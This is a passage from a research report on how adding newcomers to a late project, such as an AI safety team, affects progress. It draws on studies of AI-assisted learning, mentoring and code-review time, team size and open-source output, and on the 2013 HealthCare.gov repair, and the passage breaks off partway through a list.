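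AI can also hide how little someone understands. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a simple game with either an AI agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent group built better first versions but understood their own code much less well. When everyone then extended their game without the agent, the agent group did little better than the others, despite starting from better code. Within the agent group, the weaker programmers' first versions were as accurate as the stronger programmers'. A manager who judged newcomers by finished work could not have told which were ready for something harder.

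*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers completed tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Those given an AI assistant were not significantly faster. They averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, compared with 67% for the other developers. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, noted that the gap was largest on debugging. People who used the assistant to explain code or concepts averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on how they used it, while those who relied on it to write or debug the code averaged between 24% and 39%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who used it for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

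One trial had the opposite result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that Contractor and Reyes found access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were again concentrated among people who asked for explanations.

AI can probably help newcomers become competent sooner if they use it to learn, but a deadline gives them more reason to use it just to finish their tasks. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes teams whose deadlines already assume AI use, which can lead junior developers to rely on it before they know enough to judge its output.

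These experiments lasted hours, not months, and most of the participants were students. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, as did Anderson and colleagues, and Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Both models are far weaker than the ones AI companies use now. A stronger model can explain a system better, but it also leaves a newcomer with less to work out.

### Newcomers to AI safety research

Nobody seems to have published ramp-up times for a frontier AI safety team. The nearest evidence comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays and mentors people to do safety research whether or not they have done any before. Anthropic planned for the first cohort, in 2025, to work full time for six months, with the aim that each fellow would be first or joint first author of a paper. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the cohort had 10 to 15 people, and more than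 80% produced papers. Shen and Tamkin's trial came out of the same programme.

Anthropic says that over 80% of fellows in its earlier cohorts produced papers, which shows that carefully selected newcomers with good mentors can usually complete a piece of research in about half a year. Later cohorts last four months, but the figure can't be read as a success rate for that length of time because the first cohort had six.

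Fellows also avoid much of what slows down a new employee. They mostly use public models and outside computing services, so they have little need to learn Anthropic's internal tools or wait for permission to use them. Their projects can each stand alone, so the work is unusually easy to divide. And a published paper may not help a safety team with an urgent problem. The programme is weak evidence for how soon newcomers could help investigate a fault in an unreleased model, though it is good evidence for what they can do on separate projects.

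The software figures probably apply best to the parts of safety work that are software engineering, such as building monitoring tools or running established evaluations. Newcomers are likely to take longer to become useful in research. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a change passes its tests, but a researcher may wait days for an experiment and then not know whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. But the tools and models at an AI company change so quickly that established staff have to keep relearning them too, which narrows a newcomer's disadvantage.

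At a reasonable guess, a strong engineer who has AI tools and is given access promptly would make a first contribution within two weeks and work steadily on well-defined tasks after one to three months. They would probably still need about a year before they could do central tasks, since there is little evidence yet that AI speeds up the learning those tasks depend on. If those guesses are right, a newcomer who joined at the start of an 18-month crunch period could spend the last six months on central work. In a six-month crunch period, they would still be doing routine tasks at the end.

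## How much expert time newcomers consume

A newcomer who learns quickly can still set a project back if experts spend more time on them than the newcomer's work is worth. Researchers have measured the time spent on code review fairly well, but estimates of the time spent teaching and answering questions are mostly guesses by experienced practitioners.

### Six uses of an expert's time

| Use | Example on a safety team | When it ends |
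|---|---|---|
| Selecting people | Reading applications and marking test tasks | Before the newcomer starts |
| Initial teaching | Explaining how the team runs its evaluations | Mostly within the first weeks |
| Answering questions | Working out why an experiment won't start | Falls during ramp-up, but not to zero |
| Choosing tasks | Finding work that is useful and not too hard | Falls as newcomers learn to choose for themselves |
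| Reviewing work | Checking a new evaluation before anyone relies on it | Continues, with less time on each piece of work |
| Repairing mistakes | Rerunning tests that a faulty script spoiled | Continues for as long as people make mistakes |

In Jones's break-even formula, temporary demands on experts' time count toward X, the expert effort a newcomer must make up for. Review and repair continue, so they reduce N, what the newcomer adds each day. They can grow after ramp-up, because a newcomer who produces more gives reviewers more to read.

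### What researchers have measured

The best timings come from Google, where a colleague must check every code change. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, drew on 12 interviews, a survey of 44 people and the records of 9 million reviewed changes. They also tracked what reviewers did on their computers for five weeks in late 2016. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing (median 2.6). Developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as others.

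The median developer wrote three changes a week and reviewed four, spending about 40 minutes on each review. At that rate, an established developer's changes take about two hours a week to review. A newcomer's changes get twice as many comments. If they also take twice as long to review, a rough estimate for one newcomer is four hours a week.

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) measured how much mentoring reduced output, rather than how many hours it took. They studied software engineers at a large online retailer, comparing teams that sat together with teams spread across buildings or cities, before and after the pandemic closed the offices. Their records for that period cover 1,055 engineers and 174,014 review comments.

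While the offices were open, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main codebase than those on scattered teams, at a firm where engineers typically wrote about two a month. The gap disappeared when everyone worked from home. After the firm began requiring three office days a week, experienced engineers who sat with their teams again wrote less, while recent hires on those teams introduced fewer bugs.

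Engineers on scattered teams also mentored people, so this comparison leaves out some of the time that mentoring takes. It may also include time that people who sit together spend chatting about other things.

Most of the evidence on the time experts spend on initial teaching, answering questions and choosing tasks for newcomers comes from interviews and surveys. A team leader in *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* (2024) said that the team often had to assign people to support a newcomer, which caused delays. Interviewees in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) wanted employers to count mentoring as part of a mentor's job. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) drew on interviews with 32 developers and 15 managers to identify three common strategies for choosing newcomers' tasks. Accounts like these show that newcomers take up experts' time,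 but not how many hours.

In *Patterns of Project Management Risk Reduction*, Cockburn guessed from his experience of software projects that one novice may halve an expert's productivity, two may cut it to a third, and three may stop the expert's own work altogether. In a 40-hour week, the first novice would take up 20 hours of the expert's time. The plausible range for a newcomer's early weeks is therefore from about four hours a week, for review alone, to 20.

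The time experts spend mentoring seems to make newcomers more active. *Onboarding in Open Source Software Projects* (2013) found that newcomers with mentors were roughly three times as active as those without, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Who loses the hours

Averages understate the harm because most questions go to the people who know the most. In 70% of the reviews that Emanuel and colleagues studied, the reviewer had been at the firm longer than the author. On a late project, the same people are often working on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the project finishes.

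Suppose a team of 20 people, each working 40 hours a week, takes on ten newcomers who each need four hours of expert time a week. Helping them takes 40 hours a week, which is only 5% of the team's 800. But if only five of the 20 can answer the newcomers' questions, each of those experts loses eight hours a week. If those five are also the only people who can do the remaining 2,400 hours of critical work, the project takes 15 weeks instead of 12.

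| Who helps the newcomers | Hours a week left for critical work | Weeks to finish |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 200 | 12 |
| All 20 people, two hours each | 190 | 12.6 |
| The five experts, eight hours each | 160 | 15 |
| The five experts, with time lost to interruptions | 133 | 18 |

The last row assumes that each expert spends her eight hours in 16 half-hour conversations and needs 20 minutes after each one to concentrate fully again. The 20 minutes is Cockburn's estimate. On one of his projects, he found that a designer who fixed a fault in old code lost about an hour in addition to the time the fix took.

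An uneven split of the questions could be worse still. If one expert gets half of them, she loses 20 hours a week. If nobody else can do her 480 hours of the critical work, she needs 24 weeks to finish it, even without counting interruptions.

The ten newcomers might produce far more than 40 hours of useful routine work a week, but the project would still finish late if none of it was on the critical path. They can bring the finish date forward by taking over routine work that the experts now do. An expert who hands over ten hours of this work a week and spends eight on newcomers gains two hours for critical work. Before adding people, a manager should find out how much of the experts' routine work newcomers could take over.

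### More work to check

AI tools can answer many of the questions a newcomer would otherwise ask a colleague. They also let the newcomer produce more work, which someone may have to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

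Company-wide, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled, these shares imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The number of reviewers grew by a similar factor, so each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or received no human review. The number with no human review grew about ninefold.

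The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which He and colleagues took as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the revert rate doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. A safety team should worry more about the unnoticed faults, because a faulty evaluation can produce a reassuring result that nobody questions.

Most of these developers were presumably not newcomers, but the study is the best available evidence of what happens when a team produces more work than its reviewers can handle. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its use, so a more cautious company might see a smaller increase in output and less strain on review.

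In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, comparing programming languages that Copilot officially supported with others. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer changes of their own.

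The extra reviewing can't explain much of that 19% by itself. Sadowski and colleagues cite a survey in which open-source developers said they spent 6.4 hours a week on review, and 6.5% of that is only about 25 minutes. Core developers may have found the new code harder to check, or may have cut back for other reasons. Copilot in 2021 was far weaker than today's tools.

AI probably shifts experts' time from teaching to checking more than it reduces the total. Suppose a newcomer needs three hours of answers and two hours of review each week. If AI halves the questions and doubles the newcomer's output, answers take 1.5 hours and review takes four, so the total rises from 5 hours to 5.5. The team gets twice as much work from the newcomer, but the experts have half an hour less for the critical path. Automated review can reduce the load when a test can show whether the work is correct. It helps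 less when an expert has to judge whether the newcomer tested the right thing.

### The shortage of supervisors in AI safety

MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Drawing on these interviews, Zurek reported a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor beginners. The interviewees called this shortage a major bottleneck because, even when there is money to hire more juniors, each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality falls. They also said that senior engineers use AI tools much better than juniors, who often accept badly designed code that someone has to rewrite.

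This is a summary of impressions, so we can't use it to work out how many juniors are too many. But MATS exists to train newcomers and has little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to absorb. The interviews also showed that internal headcount rules kept some larger organisations from hiring, even though they clearly had the capacity to grow.

In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and about 20 mentors. MATS asked the mentors what they would give up to take on one more scholar, and 95% said time on their own projects. Yet the mentors would have preferred more scholars than MATS could afford to admit. Many evidently thought the time was well spent, and one of the benefits they mentioned most often was progress on their own projects.

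The number of fellows per mentor at MATS has fallen since the programme began. The *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, or 4.4 fellows per mentor. The *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Each fellow doesn't necessarily get more attention now, because several mentors may share a group and each give it less time.

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. If messages and reading drafts take another hour and a half per fellow, a mentor with three fellows would spend 7.5 hours a week on them, nearly the eight hours that delayed the project in the earlier example.

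Newcomers to a company's safety team would probably need more expert time than MATS fellows. The fellows work on independent projects, so their mentors don't have to fit the results into a system that other people depend on. Anthropic has published how many of its own fellows produce papers, but figures for the hours their mentors spend don't seem to be public.

### Choosing people who need less help

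Many organisations reduce the load on their experts by hiring only people who need little supervision. MATS found that these organisations rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, because a bad choice would use up supervision they can't spare. To build safety research into products, AI companies often choose their own engineers, who already know the systems.

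Selecting newcomers also takes expert time. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 429 applicants, and its mentors generally screened them with demanding questions and tasks. Reading that many applications at five minutes each would take about 36 hours. MATS paid an outside company to test programming skill, but it could afford to test only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so the mentors had to read every application to decide whom to test. One mentor rejected two applicants, one with a perfect score and one with a near-perfect score, and later wished for applicants with more programming experience.

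Careful selection can still save expert time. If an expert spends 20 hours finding someone who will need two hours of help a week instead of five, the team recovers the time in about seven weeks. The search is therefore worthwhile in a six-month crunch but not in a one-month emergency, unless the organisation chose the people beforehand.

It is also hard to tell who will need little help. Organisations told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Strict selection also excludes most of the available people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. This is reasonable if supervision is the constraint, but a large surge would have to include people who need more supervision.

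Research managers, who track projects and help fellows when they get stuck, can take over some of the supervision. The median mentor in the MATS winter programme said research managers had given them four more productive hours and helped them get 10% more done. Four hours is a small saving if it covers the whole programme, though the median scholar reported gaining ten hours. Research managers don't have to be great researchers, so organisations may be able to ease the shortage of research managers by recruiting from other fields.

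Newcomers can also help each other. In a MATS alumni survey, 82% said their peers provided much or most of the programme's value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Newcomers who start together may therefore each need less expert time than those who start one by one, as long as someone notices when they teach each other mistakes.

### Giving all the newcomers to one teacher

In his comment on *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law*, Prechelt described a single-teacher arrangement similar to one that Cockburn called "Day Care". In Cockburn's version, the newcomers build a small part of the real system, perhaps 5 to 15%, and join the main team as they become able to contribute.

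Cockburn compared it with sharing the newcomers out evenly. Suppose there are X experts, who each produce 1 unit of work when left alone, and N newcomers, who each produce n. With one teacher, who does no other work, the team produces

(X − 1) + N × n

If the experts share the newcomers, each has N/X of them. On Cockburn's guess that one newcomer halves an expert's output and two cut it to a third, each expert produces 1 / (N/X + 1), which equals X / (X + N). The team then produces

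X² / (X + N) + N × n

The table gives the totals for four experts, with newcomers who produce a tenth as much as an expert.

| Newcomers | Output with one teacher | Output with newcomers shared out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 (no teacher needed) | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

With three or more experts, having a single teacher is better than sharing the teaching as soon as there are two newcomers. Cockburn thought sharing was better when newcomers and experts were equal in number, but this came from a slip in his printed formula, which divides by N + 1 instead of N + X.

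Even with a single teacher, the team produces less than before until it has more than ten newcomers. Once each newcomer produces half as much as an expert, three are enough to raise the team's output above its original level. The team loses a fixed amount of expert work, the teacher's own, instead of an amount that grows with every newcomer, so the arrangement suits a large group better than one or two people.

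The model also assumes that one person can teach any number of newcomers. If a teacher divides a 40-hour week equally among eight newcomers, each gets five hours, and if there are 12, each gets little more than three. If she also reviews all their work, it queues up waiting for her. Cockburn thought that a teacher with more than about six newcomers would need to design a series of tasks for them, which takes time that a late project may not have.

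How long the critical work takes depends on who does the teaching. In the earlier example, suppose one of the five experts takes over all 40 hours of help and the other four can share her critical work. They finish in 15 weeks, the same as if all five had helped for eight hours each and lost no time to interruptions. With interruptions, they would have finished in 18 weeks, so choosing a single teacher from the five saves only the time lost to interruptions. If nobody else can do her part of the critical work, that part stops.

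A better choice is someone outside the five who knows the system well enough to teach it, perhaps because she learned it recently. If she can answer every question, the project still finishes in 12 weeks. If she has to pass a quarter of the questions to the experts, they lose a combined ten hours a week and finish about four days late, provided she asks the questions in batches.

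## Whether people in larger teams produce less

Team members still have to spend time coordinating after experts have finished training the newcomers. If coordination takes a lot of time, people in large teams should each produce less than people in small ones. Researchers have tested this by comparing output per person across teams of different sizes.

In 1913, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that each person in a group achieves less as the group grows. Psychologists now call this the Ringelmann effect, and usually explain it by coordination problems or by social loafing, where people try less hard because others share the job. A larger team can still produce more in total. If each member of a team of 20 produces 80% as much as each member of a team of ten, the larger team produces 60% more.

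### Opposite results from open-source projects

Open-source software projects keep public records of every commit (a saved change to the code), including its author and time. Two groups of researchers from ETH Zurich reached opposite conclusions from these records.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, divided the histories of 164 projects into five-day windows and counted the commits and active developers in each. On average, commits rose in proportion to the number of developers raised to the power 4/3. Doubling the developers therefore multiplied output by about 2.5, so each person produced about a quarter more. For the Apache web server, the same doubling multiplied output by 2.8.

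They suggested two causes. One commit can prompt others, such as a fix to a colleague's new code. Contributions are also very uneven, so a larger group is more likely to include one of the few people who do most of the work. In their model, unevenness alone makes output grow as the number of people to the power 1/μ, where a lower μ means that very large contributions are more common. Apache's μ was 0.92, so doubling the number of people would multiply output by only 2.1. Some of the remaining increase may come from busy weeks, such as those before a release, when more developers contribute and each does more.

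Ingo Scholtes and two colleagues studied 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each. They counted everyone who had committed code in the previous 295 days as a team member, and found no project in which output per person rose with team size. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) replied that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work. They added that the rise in output per person they had found fades once more than 30 to 50 developers are active, and that Scholtes's team had picked only large projects.

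Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested that reply by applying each group's method to the other's projects. They found rising output per person in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects using Sornette's method, and falling output per person in 130 of Sornette's 159 projects using Scholtes's method. The results evidently depended more on the method than on the projects.

Each method also had a bias. Sornette's group averaged only the statistically significant results, which tended to discard periods when extra people made little difference. Scholtes's group included each project's first months, when one or two people may upload code they wrote earlier and so look very productive. After Gut and Goldman corrected both biases, Sornette's method still showed rising output per person in about 85% of all the projects, and Scholtes's showed it in about 37%.

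The remaining gap probably exists because the methods measure different things. Sornette's method tests whether people do more in weeks when many colleagues are active, while Scholtes's tests whether each member produces more when a project has more members. A manager deciding whether to hire needs to know the second.

### A sample of 201 projects

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) built a more careful sample. Their study isn't an independent check, since three of the four researchers had worked on the 58-project study.

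They began with a database of more than 125 million repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Only 1.8 million were original projects with several developers and a reasonable amount of activity. Most had tiny teams, so the researchers sampled separately from ten bands of team size, the smallest covering 2 to 4 people and the largest 872 to 1,711. The final 201 projects together had more than 100,000 developers and 3 million commits. For each 42-week period, the researchers counted everyone who had contributed code as the team.

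Gote and colleagues measured output in eight ways, including commits, characters changed, functions changed and two measures of code complexity. Output per person was lower in larger teams on all eight measures. With no other adjustment, it was proportional to team size raised to a power between −0.20 and −0.34, so doubling the team size was associated with 13 to 21% less output per person. Team size explained at most 11% of the variation.

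They then adjusted for the number of colleagues whose code each developer edited and the share of edits made to other people's code. The powers became −0.36 to −0.52, so each doubling of team size went with 22 to 30% less output per person. These models explained a third to a half of the variation.

The adjustment makes the fall steeper because developers who edited more colleagues' code produced more, and larger teams had more such developers. Gote and colleagues argued that this can hide the harm done by team size, and can even make output per person seem to rise in a sample made up mostly of small projects. But anyone who changes a lot of code will edit more colleagues' code, so the adjustment partly removes differences in output itself. Doubling a team also changes who edits whose code. The unadjusted fall of 13 to 21% may therefore be a better guide for a manager.

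Before adjustment, output per person appeared to peak in teams of 7 or 19 people on two of the eight measures. The peaks disappeared after adjustment, and Gote and colleagues warned against reading either number as an ideal team size.

### Total output still rises

If each person in a team twice the size produces 22 to 30% less, the team produces 1.4 to 1.56 times as much in total. The table extends the adjusted results to larger teams, starting with ten people who each produce one unit.

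| People | Total output with the smallest fall per person | Total output with the largest fall per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 15.6 | 13.9 |
| 40 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| 80 | 37.8 | 27.1 |

The first ten extra people add as much as four to six of the original members. That is close to the result for the earlier hypothetical team, in which every pair spent an hour a week together and growing from 10 people to 20 raised working hours by 35%. But that team got less done with 30 people than with 20, while Gote and colleagues' adjusted results show no such limit. Most pairs of contributors in a real project with hundreds of people presumably never need to talk to each other.

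### What this means for late projects

Gote and colleagues treated falling output per person as a form of Brooks's law, but the law is a stronger claim. Adding people delays a project only if it reduces the team's total output before the deadline. If output per person varies as a power of team size, total output falls as the team grows only when the exponent is below −1, and the exponents they found were well above that.

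Their results don't refute the law either, because it concerns people who join late. Gote and colleagues compared teams of different sizes, regardless of when the members had joined. Over a 42-week period, a team could also lose two months to training, make up the loss over the next seven, and look more productive overall. A project due at the end of those two months would have had the loss without the later gain.

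Open-source teams also differ from paid ones in that someone who corrects a single spelling mistake counts as a full member, and popular projects attract many such people. Average output per person can therefore fall even if nobody slows down. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Scholtes's team still found falling output per person after leaving out everyone who had committed only once.

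### How well the result has held up

Gut and Goldman did not reanalyse the 201 projects, but the bias they found from early uploads may affect those results too. Gote and colleagues had removed the largest 2.5% of commits, partly to deal with such uploads. When Gut and Goldman applied a similar filter to the older method, the bias remained, possibly because people upload old code in small pieces. If the bias also affects the newer study, the true fall in output per person is smaller than 22 to 30%.

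*Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main analysis on ten projects, using four tools to extract the data. Output per person fell with team size every time, but often by a very different amount than in the original analysis. The table gives the unadjusted powers for the same ten projects and, in brackets, how doubling the team affects total output. Halstead effort is one of the measures of complexity.

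| Measure of output | Original data | Repeat with four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | −0.45 (1.46 times) | −0.46 to −0.54 (1.45 to 1.38 times) |
| Functions changed | −0.52 (1.39 times) | −0.90 to −0.95 (1.07 to 1.04 times) |
| Halstead effort | −0.35 (1.57 times) | −1.03 to −1.21 (0.98 to 0.86 times) |

On the last measure, doubling the team reduces total output. The choice of tool can't explain why the repeat differs so much from the original, because the four tools included the one Gote and colleagues had used, and it gave results about as steep as the others. The difference more likely arose because some of the original analysis code was missing, and Hoess and colleagues had to rebuild it with an original author's help.

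The adjustment for who edits whose code also varied with the tool used. With three tools, developers who edited more colleagues' code produced more, but with the fourth, which can't record the direction of an edit, they produced less. The evidence that output per person falls as teams grow is therefore good, but the estimate that doubling a team multiplies its total output by 1.4 to 1.56 is much less certain.

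### An experiment with teams of beginners

Large projects may differ from small ones in ways that researchers can't adjust for. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by assigning people to teams at random. They gave 47 teams of 1 to 32 people an hour to map typhoon damage in the Philippines from 1,567 tweets. Participants had at most a short tutorial beforehand.

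People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also spent less of their time classifying damage and more on the easier job of discarding irrelevant tweets. Many complained that there were too many people to coordinate, but larger teams still made better maps.

Mao and colleagues also pooled the reports of people who had worked alone, to see what the same number of people would achieve without contact. Teams of 16 or more averaged 0.54 on a combined score for accuracy and completeness, where 1 is perfect, while pooled reports from similar numbers of people averaged 0.35. The pooled reports covered more of the damage but contained more errors, probably because people working alone couldn't correct each other's mistakes. So some coordination is worth the effort, even on work that is very easy to divide.

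Only eight teams were that large. Every member was a beginner, so no expert had to spend time teaching. The experiment is a fair model of newcomers sorting flagged transcripts by themselves, but a poor model of newcomers joining a team of busy experts.

### Large teams in industry

The large commercial teams that QSM studied took about as long as average ones but cost roughly three to eight times as much. *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*, a Project Times article by two QSM employees, describes the method. They plotted average staff against the amount of new or modified code for large information technology projects. Above 100,000 lines, a wide gap in staffing separated most projects from a group with far more people. The larger this group's projects were, the worse their schedules and defect rates compared with the average.

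The cost figures add little to this. A project that takes as long as the average but costs eight times as much must have had about eight times the staff, unless its people were unusually expensive. The important point is that the extra people did not finish the work sooner. On Gote and colleagues' adjusted results, a team eight times as large produces 2.7 to 3.8 times as much, so it should finish the same job in roughly a third of the time.

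Part of the difference may come from work that has to be done in sequence, which extra people can't shorten. Part of it probably comes from the selection problem noted earlier, since the QSM staff suspected that some of these projects had been in trouble. The comparison therefore can't show whether the extra people did any harm, or how much.

### What dividing the work can save

If coordination causes the fall in output per person, a team can avoid some of it by splitting the work into modules, parts with few links between them, and giving each to a small group, as Gote and colleagues recommend. On their adjusted results, one team of 40 produces 50 to 60% as much as four completely independent teams of ten would. Real groups won't match the independent teams, because they still have to agree on how the parts fit together.

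Some direct evidence links separate code ownership to higher productivity. In *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net*, Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer (2019) measured how many characters developers changed per hour between commits in six open-source projects, including Linux and Bitcoin, adjusting for experience and code complexity. Developers were 14 to 128% more productive when they edited only their own code than when they edited only other people's.

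Few developers would gain that much, since most already edit their own code some of the time. If a developer who splits her edits equally between her own code and other people's switched to editing only her own, her output would rise by about 7% in the project with the smallest effect, 12% in Linux and 39% in the project with the largest. Some of this gain comes from knowing the code rather than from avoiding colleagues, and a newcomer starts with no code of her own.

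Limiting contact between groups can slow them down if they still depend on each other's work. Herbsleb and Mockus, in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, found that changes involving people at several sites took about two and a half times as long as similar changes at one site. Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, criticised the usual argument for modules because it treats coordination as static. A division that suits a project at the start may leave two groups waiting for each other six months later.

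Redrawing the modules also takes time from the people who know the system best, so when only a few months are left, a manager will usually do better to give newcomers work that is already separate.

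## The rescue of HealthCare.gov in 2013

In October 2013, the US government brought outside engineers into a large software project that was late. The project was HealthCare.gov, the website where people in 36 states could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's main domestic reform. The site opened on 1 October and hardly worked. Insurance under the law had to start by 1 January 2014, which left less than three months to repair the site.

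Several commentators expected Brooks's law to apply. Slate's *Obamacare's "Man Month" Problem* (2013) passed on readers' advice that the officials planning a "tech surge" should read *The Mythical Man-Month*. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist quoted in The Dish (2013), warned that training and coordinating new programmers might lengthen the job. Feld (2013) wanted a "tech retreat" instead, with fewer people and a smaller scope. By 1 December, the site worked for most users. Newcomers were only a small part of the team that repaired it, however, so the recovery does not clearly refute the law.

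### Sixty contracts and no one in charge

The site belonged to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to beSpacific, CMS awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies for the work. CGI Federal built the main marketplace software, and QSSI built the system that created accounts and checked identities. If each of the 33 companies had to coordinate with every other, there would be 528 pairs. If one company coordinated the rest, it would need only 32 links, but CMS tried to do the coordinating itself.

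The department's inspector general, HHS OIG (2017), interviewed 86 people for a case study of the project and judged that a lack of clear leadership was the most critical cause of the failure. QSSI's staff, for example, did not know that every visitor would have to go through their account system, so they built it too small.

On the first day, about 250,000 people were using the site at once, five times as many as CMS had planned for. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day. The overloaded account system also kept engineers from reaching faults in the parts of the site behind it. For example, the software sometimes queried its database more than 100 times for an operation that should have taken one or two queries. A 16-day government shutdown began on the morning of the launch and left key CMS offices with about a third of their staff.

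### The people CMS added in August

CMS had already tried adding people. Two months before the launch, it moved 60 staff from other projects to join the 51 already working on the marketplace. Some of those involved told HHS OIG that the move felt too late because the learning curve was steep. More people came in September, including CMS technical staff who knew nothing about the programme and were therefore poorly prepared to contribute quickly.

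The launch failed, as Brooks would have predicted, but it would probably have failed with the original 51 people too, because developers and testers were already months behind by August. Nobody can tell whether the people added that month slowed the project.

In the first days after the launch, CMS and its contractors sent still more people to CGI's offices in Herndon, Virginia. The teams worked from separate command centres, and nobody had both a view of the whole system and the power to act on it.

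### The first six days

The outsiders started on 18 October, the day after the shutdown ended. Todd Park, the government's chief technology officer, had assembled a group of seven, including himself. Smith (2023), one of the group's engineers, recalls that four of them came from outside government and that all had worked at start-ups or large technology companies. They understood busy websites but were new to this one and unfamiliar with its database software.

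The group spent the day driving between the White House, CMS and the contractors, with one member, Google's Mikey Dickerson, joining by phone. At each stop they asked what was wrong and how anyone knew. Engineers said they had little confidence in changing the code, tested it mostly by hand, and needed long overnight shutdowns for new releases, which often failed. Nobody could show the group how the servers were coping with the traffic.

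Late that evening at CGI's offices, the group proposed connecting New Relic, a commercial monitoring tool, directly to some of the servers, without going through the usual release process. CMS already owned licences, and one of its leaders approved the idea. Around midnight, everyone in the room could see the site's delays and errors on a screen. This work needed very little knowledge of HealthCare.gov. Someone had to notice that a basic tool was missing, know how to install it quickly, and get permission to bypass the release process.

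In *Obama's Trauma Team*, written for Time magazine, Brill (2014) instead reports that the group spent about five hours that night coding a dashboard. Both versions could be partly right, since a monitoring tool still needs a useful display. HHS OIG also found that the contractors' command centres had tools for tracking outages, response times and errors. They lacked a view across all the parts.

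Mike Abbott, an investor who had repaired Twitter's failing technology, arrived on 21 October and stayed until the 25th. He saw contractors bickering and could not work out who had been in charge of the launch. Dickerson arrived in person and took charge of the engineers. On 22 October, HHS announced that Jeff Zients, a businessman and former budget official, would oversee the repair. Zients was not an engineer, but he reported to the president and could add whatever resources he wanted.

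The new dashboard helped the team see that the site fetched everything from its main database, even the information people requested most. The team began keeping that information in a cache, a separate store that is quicker to read. On the evening of 22 October, four days after the newcomers arrived, the average time to load a page fell from eight seconds to two, according to Brill.

The next day, they told Zients and Park that they could make the site work for the vast majority of visitors by the end of November, and the president approved the plan. Until then he had been considering scrapping the site, and one of the engineers thought a replacement might take six to nine months. Deciding to repair the site may have saved more time than any single fix. CMS leaders complained to HHS OIG, however, that nobody had asked them whether the November date was realistic.

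### One room and two meetings a day

Zients and Park made QSSI the general contractor, responsible for coordinating the other contractors. QSSI had already worked on the project. It had built the account system that failed first, but it had also handled some of the more successful parts. Andy Slavitt, an executive from another part of QSSI's parent company, came in to run the QSSI team. HHS OIG reported that, by all accounts, coordination improved.

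From late October, CMS moved the scattered command centres into one control room at QSSI's site in Columbia, Maryland. Managers there assigned people by skill and availability, regardless of which company employed them. One group worked on speed and capacity, and another on faults in the code. Staff who knew the insurance rules were there to explain what the software was supposed to do.

Starting on 24 October, Dickerson held a meeting every day at 10 in the morning and another at 6.30 in the evening, each lasting about 45 minutes. He posted three rules on the wall:

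- The meetings were for solving problems, and people could assign blame elsewhere.
- Whoever knew most about an issue should do the talking, whatever their rank.
- Everyone should concentrate on the most urgent problems, such as those that would do harm within the next 24 to 48 hours.

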